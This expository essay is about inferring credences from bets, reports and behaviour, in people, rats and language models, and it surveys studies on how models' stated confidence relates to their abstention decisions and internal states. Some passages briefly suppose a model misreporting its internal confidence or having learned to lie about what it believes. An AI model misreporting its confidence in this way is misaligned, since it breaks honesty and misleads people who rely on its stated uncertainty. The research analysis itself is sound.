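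Suppose Ines and her cousin Felix are both 70% sure of an answer, and each must stake either $1 or $2 on it. Ines weighs gains and losses equally, but Felix gives losses three times as much weight. The stakes are worth this much to them:

| | Stake $1 | Stake $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 |
| Felix | 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 | 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4 |

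Ines stakes $2 and Felix stakes $1. Felix is loss averse and would need to be more than 75% sure to stake $2. An observer who ignored his loss aversion would think he was only guessing.

Their friend could do better by varying the odds and offering bets in both directions. Felix is 70% sure of his answer and weighs losses three times as heavily as gains, so he will bet that it is right only if 0.7 × the win exceeds 0.3 × 3 × the loss, which means he could win more than 9/7 of what he could lose. Greta weighs gains and losses equally but is only 7/16 (about 44%) sure of the answer, so she needs the same odds, and no bet on the answer being right will distinguish them. But to bet that the answer is wrong, Felix would have to be able to win more than 7 times what he could lose, while Greta would need more than only 7/9 of what she could lose.

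In general, if someone has credence *c* and gives losses *w* times the weight of gains, the lowest acceptable ratios of win to loss are

betting that the answer is right: *w*(1 − *c*)/*c*

betting that it is wrong: *wc*/(1 − *c*)

Multiplying the two ratios gives *w*². For Felix this is 9/7 × 7 = 9, so *w* = 3. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives the square of *c*/(1 − *c*), which for Felix is 49/9. So *c*/(1 − *c*) = 7/3 and his credence is 0.7. This works only if he gives losses the same weight in both kinds of bet. Persaud's method uses wagers in only one direction, so it can't separate confidence from loss aversion in this way.

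Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, tested whether loss aversion affects betting by varying the stakes. Thirteen people judged whether briefly flashed letters formed a word, then bet on their answer. The low stake was always 50p, and the high stake was £1, £2, £5 or £10. As the high stake rose, people chose it less often after correct answers, although they were just as good at recognising the words. In the best-fitting model, the weight on losses relative to gains averaged 2.74, where 1 would mean no loss aversion.

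In Felix's case, raising the high stake to $10 would make no difference, because his possible gains and losses would grow in proportion. In Fleming and Dolan's model, each extra pound matters less than the one before, and this decline is faster for winnings than for losses, so a person needs more confidence to choose a larger stake.

When the letters were hardest to see, people's bets were also worse at separating their right answers from their wrong ones with a £10 high stake than with a £1 one. A measure of this ability fell from 0.91 to 0.50. The larger stake seems to have hidden some of the information about their confidence, so working out how much confidence each stake requires may not fully correct for the effect of the stake.

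### Comparing wagers with reports

Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, compared reports and wagers in the same task. Students memorised strings of letters without knowing that the strings followed rules. They then learned that there were rules, but not what the rules were, and judged whether new strings obeyed them. After each judgement, 40 students staked one or two sweets on being right, and 30 others said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. The researchers defined guessing as having no more idea of the answer than someone who had flipped a coin.

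Another 30 students made bets in which they could not lose anything. After each judgement, they picked one of two face-down cards, one of which was worth a sweet. They could then bet on either their judgement or the card, and they won a sweet if they were right. This resembles matching a bet to a lottery, but with only one lottery, which offers a 50% chance.

| Measure | Share of answers with low confidence | Accuracy of all answers |
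|---|---|---|
| Staking one sweet instead of two | 63% | 65% |
| Saying "guessing" | 46% | 67% |
| Betting on the card | 28% | 71% |

People appeared least confident when they staked sweets. Risk aversion also seemed to affect only this measure. Dienes and Seth asked students how much they would pay for a lottery ticket, and found that the less students would pay, the less well their stakes distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. They found no such relationship for reports or for bets on the card.

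So neither bets nor reports are always better. Reports separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as bets on the card did, but the bets avoided doubts about what students meant by "guessing".

Even when students bet on the card, their judgements had been right 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so they must have picked up something about the rules. Dienes and Seth conclude that people can know things without being aware that they know them. It is hard to infer the students' credences from these choices, because how they sorted the strings suggests that they had some idea which ones obeyed the rules, while their bets suggest that they had none. Neither kind of choice is obviously better evidence of what they believed.

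Measuring people's attitude to risk separately may not be enough to correct their wagers for it. *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* tried this with a version of the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people choose between packs of cards that win or lose money. Risk aversion explained only some of people's low wagers. The separately measured aversion also did not correlate with the aversion people showed during the task, so a correction based on one might be wrong for the other.

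### How long a rat will wait

Animals can't say how sure they are, so researchers sometimes let monkeys choose between a small, certain reward and a larger one given only for a correct answer. *Metacognition in human decision-making* calls the certain option a "sure bet". A monkey that chooses it may be unsure of the answer, or it may have stopped attending to the task.

In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) observed a decision and a sign of confidence on the same trial. They trained ten rats to smell a mixture of two odours and go left or right depending on which was stronger. A correct choice earned a drop of water after a delay of 0.5 to 8 seconds. A wrong choice earned nothing, but the rat received no signal that it was wrong. The rat could keep waiting or leave and start another trial. The researchers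 also withheld the water after a small share of correct choices to measure how long the rats were willing to wait.

A rat that is confident it chose correctly has more reason to wait. But as the seconds pass without any water, it should become less confident, and it should leave once it could expect to earn water faster elsewhere. Lak and colleagues worked out the best time to leave. If *c* is the rat's credence that it chose correctly, τ describes how slowly rewards tend to arrive, and *k* is the number of rewards per second it could earn by leaving, then

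waiting time = τ × ln[*c*/(1 − *c*) × (1 − *k*τ)/(*k*τ)]

The experiment set τ at 1.5 seconds. With two made-up values of *k*, the formula gives these waiting times:

| Credence that the choice was correct | *k* = 0.2 | *k* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.5 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 0.9 | 4.6 seconds | 2.7 seconds |

A rat that is 0.9 confident but could get a lot of reward elsewhere waits about as long as one that is 0.7 confident and could get less. Felix's stakes raised the same problem, with money instead of time. Boyd-Meredith, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *A cognitive process model captures near-optimal confidence-guided waiting in rats*, point out that earlier models also left out the time it takes a rat to move on. Comparing one rat's waits with each other is therefore safer than comparing different rats.

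The real rats behaved much as the formula predicts. Their accuracy ranged from chance when they left early to nearly perfect when they waited longest. With easier mixtures, they waited longer after correct choices but left sooner after mistakes. A habit of waiting a fixed time for each mixture can't explain this, because the rats waited different times for the same mixture. They might still have learned to wait longer whenever an odour *seemed* stronger, without judging how likely they were to be right. A functionalist could reply that the resulting state is a credence if it affects waiting and other behaviour in the way confidence should.

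In four of the rats, the researchers temporarily silenced part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. These rats chose as accurately as before and waited as long on average, but their waiting times now predicted less accurately whether they were right. Perhaps they had lost some of their confidence signal, or perhaps the signal remained elsewhere in the brain but no longer guided their waiting, as in the case of Holmes. Lak and colleagues leave open whether this region calculates confidence or receives it from elsewhere.

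Other research suggests that the link isn't limited to one task or species. In *Bounded optimality of time investments in rats, mice, and humans*, all three species waited longer when they were more likely to be right. In *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Masset, Ott and colleagues argue that a real representation of confidence should work for more than one sense and guide more than one kind of behaviour. They report finding one in single neurons. This supports Christensen's idea that one state produces many effects, although most of the effects Masset and Ott mention, such as investing time, effort or money, are choices.

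### Whether a report is also a choice

When Ines says "70%", she is making a choice. If choice dispositions include what people would say when asked, the determination claim is easier to defend, because two people who bet alike but would report different credences then have different choice dispositions.

Reports of confidence help even with Vera and Walt, who have the same preferences under Jeffrey's theory but different credences. If saying "I am 75% sure I will win" is an option like any other, they rank it the same way and will give the same answer when asked. At least one of them must then be reporting the wrong credence, either because they are mistaken about it or because they don't want to report it accurately.

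The evidential claim gets less support, because an observer still has to know what people want when they answer and what they mean. Most people seem to want to tell the truth, like the participants in Healy and Kagel's experiment who gave the correct odds even though doing so lowered their chance of winning. But Ines might say "70%" to sound modest when she is 90% sure.

People also don't always answer the question they were asked. *Multifaceted confidence in exploratory choice* (2025) describes two experiments in which people could pick an option they knew less about, or one that had paid less so far. Their confidence depended on which kind of option they picked. In the first experiment, with about 150 people, the researchers asked about confidence in the immediate reward and in the total reward, and found no significant difference between the answers. We might have expected a difference,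 because exploring can reduce the next reward but raise the total. Perhaps people reported a general feeling of confidence instead of a credence in each proposition.

Some signs of confidence are harder to control deliberately. In *The relationship between confidence and gaze-at-nothing oculomotor dynamics during decision-making* (2025), people who reported more confidence in a choice had usually decided faster. The average correlation between confidence and decision time was between −0.26 and −0.32 in three of the four experiments, and weaker in the other. In one experiment, confidence was also the only measured variable that predicted how long people looked at the images they were choosing between. These signs could help check a report, but we can't assume that confidence caused the speed, because an easy decision might make people both quick and confident.

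### Wanting to think well of oneself

Ines may report that she is good at quizzes because she likes to think so. In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011) studied how people revise such opinions. They gave 656 students an IQ test, then feedback on how they had done compared with others. The feedback was sometimes wrong, and the students knew how it was generated. The researchers repeatedly measured the students' beliefs, using payments that rewarded honest answers.

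Suppose Ines has a credence of 0.5 that she did better than most people, and gets messages about this that are right three times out of four. A favourable message should triple her odds, from 1:1 to 3:1, and raise her credence to 0.75. An unfavourable one should divide her odds by 3, so one of each should leave her credence at 0.5.

But suppose she only doubles her odds after a favourable message and divides them by only 1.5 after an unfavourable one. One favourable message then raises her credence to 0.67 instead of 0.75, and one unfavourable message lowers it to 0.4 instead of 0.25. After one of each, her odds are 2/1.5, or 4:3, so her credence has risen to about 0.57 even though the messages cancel out.

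According to the version of *Managing Self-Confidence* published in 2022, the students gave favourable feedback much more weight than unfavourable feedback and revised their beliefs too little overall. Both errors were smaller in an experiment where the students' egos weren't at stake, so difficulty with probability can't be the whole explanation.

This shows that people's feelings about themselves affect the numbers they give, but their credences might be more accurate than their reports. Honest answers paid best, but exaggerating can cost very little. With the list of lotteries and an $8 prize, for example, overstating a credence by 10 points costs about 4 cents on average, which someone might gladly give up to feel or look cleverer.

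Mobius and colleagues also found that many students didn't want to learn more about their ability, and that lower confidence made students more likely to avoid it. So their confidence affected a choice other than what number to report. This is some evidence that the reports reflect real credences, but it doesn't show that the credences are as flattering as the reports.

Raising the prize to $800 would be a better test, because the same exaggeration would then cost $4 on average. If the bias disappeared, it was probably only in the reports. If it remained, the students might believe what they said, or they might enjoy betting on themselves enough to pay for it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask the students to advise a friend who will bet on their results and keep any winnings. A student who is only showing off has a reason to give the friend a more modest number, at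 least if she cares more about the friend's winnings than about the friend's opinion of her.

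## How credences are read from a language model

Ines can say how sure she is of a quiz answer, or she can bet on it. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also give a number for its confidence when asked, and accept or refuse a bet. Researchers also use evidence that is hard to get from people, such as the answers a model gives when asked the same question a hundred times with no memory of its earlier answers.

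A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token of a text into a list of numbers, then passes the lists through a series of layers that revise each one using the other tokens. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The model uses the last layer's output to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into estimates of the probability that each token comes next. To write an answer, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They then usually fine-tune it, for example by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer.

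### Five ways to get a number

Suppose Ines asks a model who designed the old bridge in her town and gets the answer "Keller". She then tries five ways to find out how confident the model is in that answer.

| Method | What Ines does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | Asks how confident the model is in its answer | It writes "95%" |
| Agreement | Asks who designed the bridge 100 times, each time in a new conversation | 60 answers are "Keller" |
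| Probability of "True" | Asks whether the answer is true or false, and looks up the probability of the token "True" | 72% |
| Probe | Feeds the activations into a small classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones | 65% |
| Choice | Offers 1 point for a right answer, a penalty for a wrong one and nothing for declining to answer | It answers when the penalty is 2 points and declines when it is 3 |

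If the model's credence is *c* and the penalty is *L*, answering is worth *c* − (1 − *c*)*L* points on average. This is positive when *c* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 2/3 for a penalty of 2 and 3/4 for a penalty of 3. So if the model maximises its points, its credence is between 2/3 and 3/4.

A language model's verbalised confidence depends on the scale it is given. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a scale from 0, "completely unsure", to 100, "absolutely certain". Someone with no idea which of two answers is right should write 0 if they follow the labels, but 50 if they are reporting a credence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by offering ten phrases, each with a range of probabilities, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

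Agreement measures how often the model gives a particular answer. But a person who was 60% sure that Keller designed the bridge, and wanted to be right, would say "Keller" every time. To treat 60% agreement as a credence of 60%, we need a reason to think that the model gives each answer in proportion to its confidence in it.

The probability of "True" measures how the model responds after it has seen the answer. Seeing the name "Keller" could change how sure the model is, much as an eager offer of a rain ticket can change how sure Ines is of rain. So readings of 60% and 72% needn't conflict.

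The probe's 65% is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the statement is true, and it may be low just because the classifier is poor. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes probes that were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts. When sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" were added, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had probably picked up something other than truth.

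In practice, different methods of reading a language model's confidence give different results. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that verbalised confidence, agreement and probes are not interchangeable measures of one quantity.

### Whether there is a credence to measure

Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers mean it literally when they attribute credences to models. They also argue that it is plausible but unproven that models have credences, and that current methods of measuring credences may fail to detect them even if they exist.

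One argument for taking researchers literally when they attribute confidence to a language model is that other readings fit poorly. "The model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" might be shorthand for a probability about the next token, but the sentence is about a film. It might instead describe a useful number that researchers have trained the model to produce. But many of these researchers say they want honest models that report their actual confidence, and this aim makes sense only if the models have some confidence to report.

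Keeling and Street also think that when researchers attribute credences to a model, they mean states that help cause its behavior, as credences do in people. If researchers meant only a pattern of choices, they would cite consistent choices as evidence, not the model's reports and repeated answers. So they are not relying on the constitutive claim.

Whether language models have credences is harder to establish. A model trained on human writing would learn to write "I'm 75% sure" whether or not it had credences, so Keeling and Street set such reports aside. A better argument is that credences would explain some of what models can do, such as finding their way around a simulated space described in text. But statistical patterns in language might explain this too. Probes show that activations carry information about what is true, but that information need not be a belief. If a model had desires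 that happened to be stronger for true propositions, a probe could predict truth from those desires. The activations might also mark statements only as true or false, without representing degrees of confidence.

Some sceptics say that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that tracking the truth may be a good way to predict text. Evolution similarly selected people for having descendants, and they ended up tracking the truth about many things. This answers the objection, but it doesn't show that any model has beliefs.

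*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs. Beliefs, unlike imaginings, are defective whenever they are false. The internal states of such a model do their job whenever they help predict text, even if they misrepresent the world. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers may give these states the further job of being true, in which case they can be beliefs.

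On this view, whether a state is a belief depends on its history. Two identical models could differ in whether they have beliefs if one team chose its training text because it was true and the other team's text was true by luck. A functionalist who looks only at what a state does now would reject this view.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues, 2025) critically examines arguments meant to debunk claims that language models have mental states. It distinguishes inflationists, who accept at least some of these claims, from deflationists, who are more sceptical.

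### What would make one reading the credence

Suppose the model does have a credence that Keller designed the bridge. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four tests for whether an internal state is enough like a belief, and a state can pass each of them to a greater or lesser degree. We can apply them to whatever the probe detected when it gave 65%:

- *Accuracy.* On questions where the model should do well, the readings should be high for true statements and low for false ones.
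- *Coherence.* If the reading is 65% for "Keller designed the bridge", it should be about 35% for "Keller did not design the bridge". Rewording the statement shouldn't change it.
- *Uniformity.* The same method should work for bridges, arithmetic and French novelists.
- *Use.* The model should use the state when it produces its answers.

A probe needs to pass more than one test, because researchers can check accuracy only with settled facts. Nearly all of these are also easy to verify online and accepted by most scientists, so a probe that detected either of those properties would pass the accuracy test. To test whether the model uses what the probe detects, researchers can alter the activations and see what changes. If they push the state towards "false", the model should become less likely to answer "Keller" and do worse at tasks that depend on knowing who designed the bridge.

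*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) infers a model's credence from its answers to many questions, without looking inside the model or equating the credence with any one output. Smolin and Wilder ask the model 16 questions about each case, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. The model gives one probability, two ratings and thirteen decisions, including bets. They then look for a single number between 0 and 1 that predicts all the answers, treating each answer as a noisy measurement of that number. They assume that the higher the number is, the more likely the model is to act as if the patient is ill in each decision. For the most capable models, one number predicts the answers well.

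This approach is in the spirit of interpretivism. Smolin and Wilder cite a version of that view from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, but don't commit to it. They grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

The method also has to fix the scale of the number, and it uses the probability that the model writes. Suppose a model regularly writes "95%" in cases where it bets as though its credence were 0.7. The method would put its credence near 0.95 and classify its bets as cautious, while an observer who started from the bets would put it at 0.7 and classify the written probability as exaggerated. The order of the model's credences, from least to most confident, is the same on both descriptions. So we could have a single number that predicts everything a model writes and still not know whether it represents a credence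 of 95% or 70%.

### Random answers and sampling settings

Keeling and Street's first objection to current methods is that a model's reports vary by chance. A program draws each token at random, so the model that wrote "95%" for Ines might write "80%" in another conversation. A single report therefore can't directly reveal a credence. Ines could instead ask many times and look at the whole spread of reports, which Keeling and Street agree could work in principle. People's reports vary too, and we still learn from them. But repetition only corrects for chance. If the model writes "95%" after nearly every answer it gives, Ines will get a steady number by asking again but learn very little from it.

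The spread also depends on a setting called temperature. If *T* is the temperature, then

probability of a token = *e*^(its score/*T*) / sum of *e*^(score/*T*) over all tokens

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a token has a probability of 0.75 and the only alternative has 0.25, so the odds are 3 to 1. Setting the temperature to *T* raises these odds to the power 1/*T*. At a temperature of 0.5 the odds become 9 to 1, and the token's probability rises to 0.90. At a temperature of 2 they become about 1.73 to 1, and the probability falls to about 0.63. If these tokens were whole answers, Ines would measure an agreement of 90%, 75% or 63% for the same model and question, depending on whether the temperature was 0.5, 1 or 2.

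Other settings limit which tokens the program can draw. Top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-*p* sampling keeps the smallest group whose total probability exceeds *p*. With *k* = 1 or *p* = 0.7, the program would always choose the token with a probability of 0.75, and agreement would be 100%.

Keeling and Street object that any credence a model has must be in the model and can't depend on a setting the user picks, such as temperature. When each answer has a single rival, changing the temperature only changes the scale, like replacing 0.7 with 7.3 in Zynda's example. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5, for instance, turns every 0.75 into 0.90. But when there are more rivals, changing the temperature can also change which answer the model seems more confident about. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model's top answer about the bridge has a probability of 0.5 and five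 rivals have 0.1 each, while its top answer about a river has 0.6 and one rival has 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5, the answer about the bridge rises to 0.83 and the one about the river to only 0.69, so the model now seems more confident about the bridge than about the river.

Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 with no limit on which tokens the program can draw. Developers typically use that temperature in training, so the resulting probabilities are the ones the model learned. Users can't always follow this advice. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 at the provider's default temperature because the service didn't let users set it.

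Keeling and Street say that, even with the right settings, nobody has explained why the spread of answers should reflect a credence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer part of an explanation. They draw 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and group those that mean the same, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right for only 60% of them. The model could then predict its training text better by making such answers a little less likely. Training should make this simple improvement, so the mismatch should disappear. But this works only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, which answer it is likely to give.

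Their theory predicts that models trained only to predict text will be well calibrated if they answer directly. In more than 650 experiments, nearly all such models were well calibrated. But many models with further training were overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning also made models poorly calibrated on mathematical problems, because the model couldn't predict which answer its reasoning would reach. On school-level problems, for example, the most common answer was almost always right, even when the model often gave other answers.

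This weakens the case for using the training temperature with the models most people use. Once developers reward a model for pleasing answers, its probabilities at a temperature of 1 partly reflect which answers earned rewards. The results also raise a problem for anyone who accepts both agreement as a measure of credence and Hofweber and colleagues' view of belief, because agreement is most trustworthy in the models that, on their view, generally have no beliefs.

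### From words to propositions

Credences are about propositions, but a model's probabilities are about tokens. Keeling and Street consider three rules for getting from one to the other. Suppose Ines asks "Did Keller design the bridge?" and the model gives these probabilities to the possible replies:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.36 |
| Other ways of agreeing, such as "sure" | 0.18 |
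| "No" and other ways of disagreeing | 0.21 |
| "Probably" | 0.15 |
| Anything else | 0.10 |

The simplest rule takes the probability of "Yes", 0.36, as the credence, but this ignores the other ways of agreeing. Adding those gives 0.54. This is still too low, because some of the remaining probability belongs to irrelevant replies. The third rule divides the probability of agreeing by the probability of either agreeing or disagreeing:

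0.54 / (0.54 + 0.21) = 0.72

Hofweber and colleagues adopt this last rule as their account of what a model's credence is. Keeling and Street reject it because it leaves out "probably", which is also a good answer. They see no obvious way to combine a 15% chance of writing "probably" with the confidence that the word expresses.

Hofweber and colleagues leave such words out because a model that writes "I'm certain" should have a high credence, and we can check whether it does only if we don't use those words to define the credence. In Ines's case, leaving them out makes little difference, since counting "probably" as agreement would give 0.69/0.90, or about 0.77. But if the model wrote "probably" 95% of the time, leaving it out would discard nearly all of the evidence.

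Meacham and Weisberg's dilemma for definitions based on theorems applies to this rule too. If the rule only stipulates what "credence" means, we still don't know whether the number does what credences do. If the rule is a claim about a state that guides the model's behaviour, it needs evidence that the number predicts more than the answer to one question. Hofweber and colleagues limit their account to "revealed belief", and say it won't work for a model that has learned to lie.

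Keeling and Street's last objection is that the probabilities depend on the wording of the question. "Is it true that Keller designed the bridge?" may produce different probabilities from "Did Keller design the bridge?", and we have no reason to think either question reveals the credence better. One could average over many wordings, but Keeling and Street want an independent reason to think the average would track a credence. Smolin and Wilder suggest what that reason could be. If a number calculated from the answers to some questions also predicts the answers to different kinds of question, it reflects more than the wording. People's answers also depend on presentation, as the experiments with sliders and payment figures showed, but we don't conclude from this that people have no credences.

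### Why good calibration doesn't settle the matter

We want a method whose numbers match a state of the model. Calibration instead compares those numbers with how often the statements are true. If statements that a model rates at 70% are true 70% of the time, its ratings are useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on those statements, but the best-calibrated method may not be the one that best matches the model's state.

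Suppose a model writes "70%" after every answer in a long quiz. For half the questions, it is in an internal state that goes with being right 95% of the time, and for the other half it is in a state that goes with being right 45% of the time. Overall it is right

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.70

of the time, so its written confidence is perfectly calibrated. But if its internal states are credences of 0.95 and 0.45, it has misreported every one of them.

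A model can also report its credences accurately and still be badly calibrated, for example if it has a credence of 0.9 in answers that are right only 60% of the time. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can hold miscalibrated beliefs in good faith.

Keeling and Street quote Stephanie Lin and colleagues as saying that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. A model that has read many weather forecasts could write "70%" wherever a good forecaster would. It might do this by matching phrases, with no state that resembles being 70% confident of rain. Or it might estimate how likely rain is, and use that estimate both to write the forecast and to decide whether to recommend an umbrella. In the second case, a functionalist would have good reason to call that estimate a credence, even if the model learned to make it by imitating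 people.

Researchers could try to distinguish a model's credence from the probability it states by asking it the same questions twice, having it answer first as a nervous beginner and then as a boastful expert. The stated probability should change with the role. If some internal state stayed the same and still predicted which answers were right, it would be a better candidate for the model's credence than either stated probability. The test would fail if playing a role also changed what the model treated as true.

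### When the report and the bet are both text

Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nobody can pay a language model for accurate reports the way economists pay people, and that it isn't clear a model would care about money if it had any. They conclude that bets and scoring rules don't work on models as they do on people, and that we should look at activations instead.

If Ines tells her friend that she is 95% sure but refuses a bet at good odds, he can suspect that she is less sure than she said. A language model produces "95%" and "I decline the bet" in the same way, as text, and the points at stake are only words in a prompt. Developers may have trained the model to write modest numbers or to avoid gambling, so a mismatch between its report and its bet could come from two separate habits. They may also have trained it to be consistent, which could produce a match.

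A match between the model's reported credence and its bet is especially weak evidence if both come from one conversation. The model's earlier replies become part of its input, so it could choose a bet that fits the "95%" it has just reported. Ines should ask for the report and offer the bet in separate conversations.

Still, a report only answers a question about how likely something is, while a bet also depends on what the model stands to gain or lose. If a model changes its bets sensibly as the odds change, we learn something that we couldn't learn from the report alone. Smolin and Wilder test this by describing the same decision in three ways. They tell the model that it should act if the probability is above one third, that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it can win 2 points or lose 1. Anyone who maximises expected points should act at the same credence each time.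 Some choices also have consequences outside the conversation, since people now let models run code and operate other software, although a model makes those choices by writing text too.

Even if people's reports don't count as choices, it is hard to find a principled reason to exclude a language model's reports from its choices. If they are included, a critic who wanted to refute the claim that choices determine credences would need two models that would write the same things in response to any input but whose internal states amounted to different credences.

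It is also unclear whose credence Ines is measuring. Philosophers have suggested that beliefs might belong to the model itself, to the model together with the text of one conversation, or to a character that it plays. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a single case depended on which reasoning came before. The credence may therefore have differed between the conversation in which Ines read "95%" and many of the hundred in which she measured agreement. If so, the 95% and the 60% could both be correct, because the 95% would describe one conversation and the 60% what the model does across many.

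## Whether a model's stated confidence matches its choices and internal states

If a model writes "95%" but declines a bet on its answer at good odds, its report may not express any credence, or the model may have a credence but handle bets badly. Researchers have compared models' reports with their decisions, mostly in 2025 and 2026. Some have also altered models' activations to see whether the reports or the decisions change.

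### Declining to answer when mistakes cost more

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered ten models the kind of choice Ines offered her model about the bridge. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty of up to 100 points. To maximise its expected points, a model should decline whenever its credence in its answer is below about 91% if the penalty is 10, or 99% if the penalty is 100.

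The models almost never declined. The table gives results for four of them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The researchers scaled the scores to the size of the penalty.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score | Score if it had followed its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
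| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty. A credence should behave this way, since a larger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. Their decisions should have changed but hardly did, even when the researchers told the models to use their confidence in deciding.

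Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had useful information about their own uncertainty but failed to act on it. The scores are weak evidence for this, because each of the ten models would have done worse by following its stated confidence than by declining every question, which would have scored 0.

The models may have kept answering for several reasons. Their stated confidence may have nothing to do with what guides their decisions. Training may also have given them a habit of always answering, just as students learn to leave nothing blank when an exam has no penalty for guessing. Or the points may not have mattered to them, in which case their choices would reveal as little about their credences as the Zen monk's do about his.

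Models sometimes decline to answer when prompted to be careful. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and got 63.7% right. When given a fifth option to abstain, it did so 56.6% of the time. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

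The researchers had asked GPT-4o for its confidence beforehand, in a separate run. This stated confidence helped predict which questions it would skip, even after they accounted for the probabilities of its answer tokens. They found the same in Gemma 3 27B and in models from DeepSeek and Qwen. But every question did have a correct answer, so a model misled by the warning may have chosen the fifth option to say that none of the others was right, rather than to decline to answer.

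The researchers also told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold. It abstained more as the threshold rose, but too often overall. When its token probabilities implied 80% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46%. Nearly identical instructions had little effect on Gemma until the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that worked best.

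### One number behind many decisions

Other experiments find a closer match. In a pilot described in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models chose how many fictional coins to stake on their answers. They were right about 99% of the time when they staked at least 40,000 coins, and much less often when they staked very few. The stakes were therefore informative about accuracy, but this doesn't show whether they would have matched a stated probability.

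*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities models state with those implied by their decisions. The researchers asked for a probability and for decisions at a series of thresholds, then inferred a second probability from the point where the decisions switched, much as one might find the row at which a person switches from a bet to a lottery. The two probabilities agreed more closely for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 than for Llama 4 and Qwen 3.6. The comparison leaves out cases where a model switched back and forth, but these were never more than 5% of the total for Claude and Gemini.

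A model's stated confidence can also be accurate on average but incomplete. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 200 patients, then diagnoses 100 of them as ill. If 40 of those 100 are ill, but only 20 of the others, the reports are accurate on average. But the model's decisions distinguish between patients to whom it gave the same number, so they seem to reflect information that the reports omit.

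*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* compares models' stated probabilities with their diagnoses, asking for each in a separate conversation. It tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, with 200 cases per task. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the diagnosis carried some information about the patient that the stated probability lacked, though often only a little. Using the diagnosis along with the probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15% for Llama.

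The researchers also checked whether a higher stated probability made a model more likely to act as if the patient was ill. It clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations. In six others, the evidence was too weak to show a steady increase. In the remaining one, Llama on patients with fever, the model was less likely to act as if the patient was ill when it stated a higher probability.

A model could fail the first test even if one credence guides both its reports and its decisions. It might have credences of 0.2 and 0.4 for two groups of patients but round both to "30%". Random variation in its reports would have a similar effect. Failing the test therefore shows that the written number is not an exact copy of whatever guides the decisions, but a single state could still produce both.

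Smolin and Wilder looked for such a state in nine models by finding the single number that best predicts a model's answers to 16 questions about each case. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: kidney disease, the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf. For the best models, the written probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. When they fitted their method to two areas and applied it to the third, it still predicted these models' decisions well. Weaker models were much less predictable.

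They also compared the probability at which each model began to act with the threshold it was told to use. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the instructed threshold whether the prompt described a probability, how bad errors would be, or a bet. Weaker models often began to act only at a higher probability when the prompt called the decision a bet.

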